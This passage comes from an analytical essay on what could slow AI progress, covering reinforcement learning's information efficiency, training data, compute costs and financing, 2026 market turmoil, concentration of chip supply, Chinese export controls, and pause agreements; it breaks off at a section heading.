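Collapse is therefore mainly a danger when synthetic text replaces human text. Language models are far more complicated than this example, and they make systematic errors that don't average out. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which mixing in human text, or using more varied text, somewhat reduced the problem.

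### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

A model can learn something new from its own output, rather than just avoid model collapse, if something outside it separates good attempts from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often do this, so reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go far better than any person without studying any human games.

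Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning makes very poor use of compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess most of it, so each token supplies about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result supplies at most one bit.

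*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a typical attempt at a task in reinforcement learning took over 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and perhaps takes a million for the longest tasks. On those figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

Even one bit is a best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

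−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average when a model succeeds on 50% of its attempts, but at most 0.08 bits when it succeeds on 1%. A model that almost always fails therefore learns very little from each attempt, which is why reinforcement learning works best on models that pretraining has already made fairly capable.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits, that graded scores can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. He expects the limits to make progress narrower, with large gains on the skills developers train and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

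*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to whether a model completes a task, while the single bit in reinforcement learning measures exactly that. Strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it feedback on every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that counting bits understates what reinforcement learning can do. But the essay agrees that a few bits can only make small changes to a strong model and could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers also still need data to prepare a model for harder tasks, because they first train it on examples of similar work.

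Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate relies partly on a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Low information per token can't explain this difference by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each further tenfold increase in compute would still help just as much. Returns get worse only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling, as it does when attempts get longer. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per contest problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one.

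Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so long attempts become affordable sooner.

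Progress since Ord's essay shows that reinforcement learning has not yet run into a serious limit. However, some of the most striking results have come in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easiest, as one would expect if Ord is right about breadth.

### Beyond human examples

Most of these methods still draw on human skill. For instance, developers pay experts to demonstrate their work, and OpenAI reportedly hired over 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than the best people at a task, no expert can show them how to improve.

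Many valuable tasks also give slow or unclear feedback. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck may decide the result. When each attempt takes a long time, developers have time for few successive training steps, even if they run many attempts in parallel.

In September 2026 Forethought replied that a lack of human examples would slow an AI-driven acceleration in research without stopping it. AI systems could produce better examples by thinking for longer, and it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought accepts that making such data from scratch is harder than collecting it from people, but argues that this makes every stage harder by about the same factor. Two stages that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be faster.

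The arithmetic is right if the factor is constant. In the feedback model of automated research, growth is proportional to A^(λ−β), so a uniform slowdown reduces the growth rate without changing the exponent. But if good data becomes harder to produce at each stage, the effect is the same as a higher β, and growth can stop accelerating.

The faster progress is accelerating, the more the slowdown would have to grow to cancel the acceleration. In Forethought's example, the second stage takes a quarter as long as the first, so the slowdown would have to grow fourfold between stages. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so the slowdown would have to grow by only 41% per doubling. Estimates of λ/β are close to 1, so the required growth could be even smaller.

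Forethought's best evidence for a roughly constant factor is that training data has been approaching the level of top experts in many areas, apparently without slowing progress. But people will find it harder to check work the further it exceeds their own ability, and longer tasks take longer to give results. Forethought expects AI to invent learning methods that need as little experience as a person does. These methods would reduce the number of results an AI system needs, but it would still have to wait for each one.

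New research methods raise a similar difficulty, because a model can't read millions of human explanations of a technique that AI has just invented. Forethought expects AI systems to write their own explanations, and would be surprised if all these problems together made the acceleration take more than twice as long. One reader objected that good research judgement in a changing field may require learning as efficiently as humans do, in which case the acceleration couldn't begin until AI systems could do that. Forethought also thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there are few detailed records of how good researchers decide what to try.

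## Rising costs and diminishing returns

Even a developer that could get all the chips, electricity and data it wanted would have to pay for them, and each further cut in a model's error costs far more than the last. How much more depends on the exponent in the scaling law. Suppose reducible error, the part that training can remove, is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Using ten times the compute then multiplies this error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

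At fivefold growth a year, training compute would take nearly nine years to rise a millionfold. If chip performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, a run with a million times the compute of today's $500 million run would then cost about $17 trillion. A slightly larger exponent greatly reduces the compute needed. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for transformers in their small experiments. At that value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the error, and halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute. Training compute would grow that much in under five years, and the run would then cost about $140 billion.

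### What a small fall in error is worth

Prediction error is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to guess. Suppose that 2% of tokens require reasoning and have five times the average reducible error, so they account for 10% of the total. A model that learned to predict them all perfectly would cut its reducible error by 10%, roughly what ten times the compute achieves, and would be far more useful than its predecessor. But extra compute may not improve those tokens most. If the gain is spread evenly, the model gets only slightly better at each token.

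Small improvements compound over long tasks, but only modestly. If a model fails at each step with a small probability f, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/f steps. Cutting f by 11% lengthens that task by 12%. A small fall in prediction error therefore brings a large gain in ability only if failures at the steps that matter fall much faster than the average error.

The record suggests that small reductions in a model's error can bring large gains in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency had added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling compute has the same effect, ten times the compute adds about 15 points, slightly more than a year's progress at the recent rate. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the model could complete tasks eight times as long with only 11% less error. The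 estimate may credit compute with some gains that came from better data and post-training, and no theory implies that the relationship must continue.

Even on these figures, a steady rise in the score takes exponentially more compute. Developers can keep paying for it only if customers value each improvement much more than the last. So far they have. Epoch AI figures from You and Bye show that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, while training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

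### What developers spend

Estimates of the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 differ by several times. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to $1-3 billion by late 2027. It relies partly on a consultancy's figures. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from $1.5 billion and projects a rise to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory stays scarce.

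Those 2030 figures assume that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of each FLOP falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% in the shortage scenario. If compute instead grew fivefold a year and chip prices followed their recent trend, the $1.5 billion run would cost $190 billion.

Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts the company's future commitments at $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that half is about $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times the third-quarter rate. If spending instead kept growing fourfold a year,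 Anthropic would spend that half by about autumn 2028.

Some of these commitments may never turn into spending. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some agreements depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

### An early forecast of a slowdown

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already have started to. It expected this because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

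CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Growth since 2020 has been only slightly slower, at fivefold a year, so the pace that CSET thought unsustainable has almost continued.

The assumption about money failed most clearly. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022. A company with that income could not have paid for today's training runs, but ChatGPT, released after the forecast, brought in customers and then investors. The chip supply also proved far from fixed, since manufacturers responded to the new demand. Engineers reduced the congestion between chips enough to train on tens of thousands of them at once.

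CSET also expected researchers to turn towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but developers put most of their money into general models. The report was right that better hardware and algorithms would matter. The obstacles it named are still among the main ones, but it badly underestimated how much money and engineering could delay them.

### Why larger investments may take longer

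A later argument from Epoch AI, written when OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, is based on uncertainty about returns and doesn't depend on money running out. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost $10 trillion or more, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

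Investors are therefore more likely to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time. They pay for one stage, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide whether to pay for the next. But larger stages take longer to prepare, because a developer that could once rent chips has to wait for new buildings and power plants, and eventually for new chip factories.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
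|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | One to two years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | Two to three years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About two years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

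Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence at every stage, which slows growth. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

In a simple version of the calculation, a 2.2-fold step takes a year at present, and each tenfold increase adds a year to that time. Three steps make roughly a tenfold increase, so each step takes about four months longer than the one before. The first takes 1.3 years and the fifth 2.7. Five steps turn $15 billion into about $770 billion, and they take ten years instead of five. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be much smaller. If a tenfold increase added only four months, the five steps would take under seven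 years.

The weak point is the assumption that investors wait for one stage to pay off before they fund the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns earlier, and that companies can shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. In 2026, developers have signed contracts for later stages while earlier ones were still under construction. Investors also get new evidence every month from the revenue of existing models, even if a particular cluster is unfinished. OpenAI's planned compute spending tripled in 2026, which was faster than the trend that was predicted to slow.

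But overlapping the stages means Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Long lead times may therefore do less to slow growth than to raise the cost of misjudging demand.

The argument also applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their compute.

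### Whether revenue can pay for the next stage

Companies usually report annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. By You and Bye's count, OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

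Anthropic's revenue was enough to cover its current computing costs. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, and just under 60% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Most of its very large reported losses came from an accounting charge that grew as the company became more valuable.

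Growth has since become less even. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers poor by the company's standards, although four such quarters would multiply revenue by 4.4. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Part of the reason was a weak reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2.

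Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole, but they matter for OpenAI because it has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Over four years that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Revenue would pass that level in a little over a year if it tripled annually, but would take more than three years at 50% annual growth.

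You and Bye offer two possible explanations for the 2026 boom. Coding agents may have become useful enough to attract many customers, as ChatGPT did in 2022, in which case growth will slow once most potential customers have adopted them. Or each new level of ability may open up a new market. In either case, revenue can't triple indefinitely, since at that rate it would match today's world economy in about six years.

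### Borrowing against future revenue

Developers can fund the next stage by borrowing against future sales instead of relying on current ones, if lenders are willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

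The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres under a similar arrangement, with support from Google.

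Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The 2.75-point gap overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the supported lenders also get repaid first. Even the full gap would add only about $0.8 billion a year to the interest on $30 billion of debt, or 2% of Anthropic's current compute spending. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, particularly as the lenders and Broadcom hope to fund over 20 gigawatts of such projects by 2028.

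That conclusion was reasonable in August, but Broadcom and Google also depend on demand for AI, so their promises would be worth least if the whole industry got into trouble. The planned expansion is also much larger than anything lenders have financed so far. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle paid for the first years of the AI boom mostly from their own earnings, but The National reports that they have lately turned to borrowing and selling shares. In June, Epoch AI found that their combined investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

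### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. AI shares started to fall soon after the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, reached a record on 6 October. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the index entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, in early November after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres. By 25 November the main index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

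Share prices are a noisy measure of whether AI is profitable. Tariffs and inflation contributed to the fall. Chip shares had also risen so much before it that they were still up 32% for the year on 4 December. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share offering ever. Its shares fell to 11% below the offer price within days, then rose to 45% above it.

Rising borrowing costs are a more direct warning, because the next stage depends on debt. CNA reports that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%. At that rate, $30 billion of debt would cost $5.4 billion a year in interest, compared with $1.7 billion at the 5.75% that Anthropic's lenders accepted. The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default also reached record highs, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh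 rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

### How a loss of confidence would reach training

A fall in share prices does not reduce the cash a developer has already raised. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September. With compute bills of $40 billion to $50 billion a year and continuing revenue, both could operate at their present scale for years. They could not keep growing on savings alone. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual compute bill to about $640 billion.

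Raising new money would get harder first. OpenAI is already seeking $20 billion in its current round, down from an original target of $30 billion or more, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Companies like CoreWeave would run into trouble sooner than the developers because they borrow heavily to build. They would cancel sites they had not started and order fewer chips. Projects with money already committed would mostly go ahead. In Anthropic's chip deal, for example, lenders release the funds in about 16 instalments as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027.

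Developers would therefore notice a shortage only when the cancelled capacity failed to appear. Chips take about seven months to go from die to operation, so if lenders had stopped funding new projects at the end of November 2026, the missing chips would have started to matter around the middle of 2027 and the missing buildings in 2028. The effect on released models would have come a few months later, because the missing capacity would first have been used for training.

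A fall in a developer's revenue could slow progress sooner. The company would still owe its lease payments, so it would have to cut spending it had not yet committed to, such as renting more chips. It would probably protect the computing that serves paying customers and the final training runs, which use a small share of research compute. Most of the cuts would then fall on experiments, so algorithmic progress could slow before the largest training runs stopped growing.

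Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the total computing power of the world's AI chips can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat. If companies spent as much on AI chips in 2027 as in 2026, and performance per dollar improved at the recent rate, the total would rise from about 54 million H100-equivalents to 105 million. If they spent half as much, it would still grow by nearly 50%, compared with about 160% if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

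## The concentration of computing power in a few companies

Very few companies can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, and fewer still can make the chips. This concentration could slow AI progress if good ideas go untested because their inventors lack compute, or if the whole field depends on a factory that might stop production. Concentration could also help, because some experiments need a cluster that only a very rich company can build.

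### Shares at each level

The supply chain is most concentrated at its start and least concentrated among the developers who use the chips.

| Level | Leading companies | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip features | ASML | All |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all |
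| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Over 90%, judged by their use of packaging and memory |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% |
| Use by frontier developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Probably under half |

Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors at 94%. That figure overstates its share of AI chips because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. That was roughly a fifth of the quarter's total, if sales for the whole year reach the 34 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier.

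Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the five largest owners held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together had about 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented from foreign cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

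The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five best-supplied frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
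| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Part of Google's own stock |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly part of Meta's own stock |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Renting computing power makes OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that partly compete with them. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips, while Google DeepMind's models compete with Anthropic's.

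### How much room the leaders have to grow

Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together they had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million, but chips take time to install, so probably only 12 million to 16 million were running. Companies used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for social media users, serve other cloud customers, or run models from smaller developers.

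This leaves the leading companies some room to outgrow the industry. In Epoch AI's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year and reaches 80% in just under five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

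The leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the industry's computing power, but once they could no longer increase that share, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling their computing power each year, they would then need total spending on AI chips and data centres to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if performance per dollar kept improving at the recent rate. Epoch AI expects that spending to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so at 2.7-fold a year it would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current economic output.

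Computing power is already becoming more concentrated in a few companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May. After that increase, a university with a fixed budget can rent about 23% less computing power.

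### How concentration could slow research

Universities have been falling behind companies in computing power for years. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI finding that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A university group with 100 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 but less than a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

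In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied the effects of this gap and found that purely academic teams had become less common in the research topics that need the most compute, especially large general-purpose models. Many academics had turned to studying and adapting models that companies had released. Universities can still invent methods with little compute, but if a method's benefit grows with scale, they may be unable to show that it is worth adopting. Besiroglu and colleagues also worried that fewer independent researchers can check what companies claim about their largest models.

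Dependence on one kind of chip may narrow research too. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the basic training method by the 1980s, but deep networks began to do well only decades later, when people started running them on graphics chips designed for video games. An idea that runs badly on today's chips may look like a bad idea, and chip designers have little reason to support it until it has users.

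Research still relies heavily on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counted mentions of chips in research papers. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year, from 251 to 472, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained far ahead. More competition between chipmakers would only partly help, because their AI chips all specialise in multiplying large matrices, and a method that needs another kind of calculation would be at a disadvantage on any of them.

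Secrecy also wastes computing power. If Google DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla rule to itself in 2022, other developers might have gone on using many times more compute than necessary on their largest runs. Companies now publish much less about their methods, and Anthropic removed from METR's report its explanation of what was speeding up its research. Staff who change companies still take some knowledge with them. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then did the same job at Anthropic.

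A disaster at a single supplier would be the most sudden way for concentration to slow AI. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, where an earthquake, a blockade or a war with China could stop them. Chips that had already left TSMC's packaging lines would keep reaching data centres for about five months. Research would continue on existing chips, but the world's AI computing power would grow very little until other factories replaced the lost output, which would take years. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces the risk.

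A smaller shock in 2026 did limited harm. During the war in Iran, Epoch AI's Josh You judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route for oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power, though it could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states. Countries can often buy fuel elsewhere at a higher price, but no other company could supply most of the chips TSMC makes.

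### One laboratory or ten

Large clusters also make some research possible. Suppose a field has 100 units of compute a year, and some ideas take 1 unit to test while others take 20. A single laboratory with all 100 units could test both kinds, but if ten laboratories had 10 units each, none could test a 20-unit idea alone that year.

| | One laboratory | Ten laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests in a year, if they run nothing else | 100 | 100 |
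| Different small ideas tested, if each laboratory picks at random from the same 100 and shares nothing | 100 | About 65 |
| Large tests finished in a year | 5 | 0 |
| Chance that someone tests a small idea that only one research director in ten believes in | 10% | 65% |

If ten small laboratories each had a tenth of the computing power of one large laboratory, each could still run a large test by spreading it over two years. The ten would then have as many results after two years as the large laboratory, but all their results would arrive at the end. The large laboratory would get a result about every ten weeks and could use each one to choose the next test.

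If ten laboratories each independently pick 10 of 100 ideas at random, the chance that all ten miss a particular idea is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Together they would therefore cover about 65 ideas on average, because some of their choices would be duplicates. If they shared their plans, they could cover all 100.

In principle, a single laboratory with the combined computing power of ten can never do worse than the ten, because it could run all the same tests. The case for ten laboratories is that a single management wouldn't choose those tests. If only one research director in ten would test a strange idea, a single laboratory has a 10% chance of testing it. With ten directors who decide independently, the chance that at least one tests it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. That advantage disappears if the directors all follow the same fashion, which is a real possibility when they hire from the same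 small group of people and compete on the same benchmarks.

The current division of computing power among the five leading developers does little to limit the size of their experiments. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Merging all five would allow experiments only about four times as large as OpenAI could run alone, and would eliminate four independent research programmes.

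The gap between those five and everyone else matters more. Small groups can find ideas that large developers then test at scale, as happened with Muon, an idea from the NanoGPT speedrun. Denain and Wu found that large developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which gives them the capacity for such tests. This division of labour works only if outsiders publish their ideas and know enough about frontier models to work on the right problems.

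### How far the followers lag

If concentration stopped knowledge from spreading, developers with little compute would fall further behind. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

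Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months between January and June 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests may be a better guide to general ability, because developers can't tune a model to them as easily. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one nine months behind can complete tasks less than a fifth as long.

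Leading companies haven't stayed ahead of each other for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the next longest lead lasted little more than three months. In the Arena ranking, where people vote on pairs of answers, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March 2026. By the usual formula, a model with a 25-point lead would win about 54% of the votes. The votes mostly reflect people's preferences, so they could miss differences on long or difficult tasks.

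Even if followers are only a short way behind the leaders, they may not be able to replace them. Followers can catch up by learning from published work and training on the output of stronger models, but both methods depend on someone else having gone first. The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in at least one area by training directly on user feedback that developers of open models may never see.

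### China under export controls

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far behind China is on hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, around 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. It cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 920 for OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025.

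Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then two other sites should have about 3.5 million each, so Horinger's computing power would fall to about 4% of the largest site's. Huawei may build bigger sites elsewhere, but chip production limits how many it can fill.

Huawei's main difficulty is memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to ninefold, which would put Nvidia's output at about 100 times Huawei's. If Huawei then smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it, it would have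 11 times its domestic supply and could reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Imports could increase China's computing power much faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would roughly quadruple the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to about a million H100s.

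Software adds to the problem. Software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation than Nvidia's software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. But shortages encourage them to design for the chips they have. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power some training.

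Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet they make the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the leading models. Rented and smuggled chips explain part of this. Chinese developers have also been good at using compute efficiently and at learning from American models. Export controls have clearly limited China's hardware but have so far had much less effect on the quality of its best models. If much of China's progress depends on American discoveries, a slowdown in the US would slow China too.

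### Why few actors can slow down more easily

The same concentration would make it easier to slow AI development on purpose. An agreement among five companies requires trust between ten pairs, while one among fifty requires it between 1,225. If each company had an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement, there would be a 77% chance that all five kept it, but only an 8% chance that all fifty did.

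Inspectors would also have fewer places to check. Nearly all advanced chips pass through a few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images of the fans on the cooling towers at Horinger's buildings to work out when the buildings started operating.

Parties to an agreement can be tempted to cheat even when there are only a few of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. The follower starts six months behind and, in the model, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If only the leader stopped, the follower would have fewer of these discoveries left to use as it got closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, but not for a long time.

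If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other will continue in secret. Monitoring can deter this only if it reveals cheating early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years a secret programme could close the gap in 5.7 months instead of 12. The agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

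The numbers come from an illustrative scenario, so the 19 months are not a forecast. The mechanism applies beyond that scenario, though, and it suggests that a long pause would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as the training of new models.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

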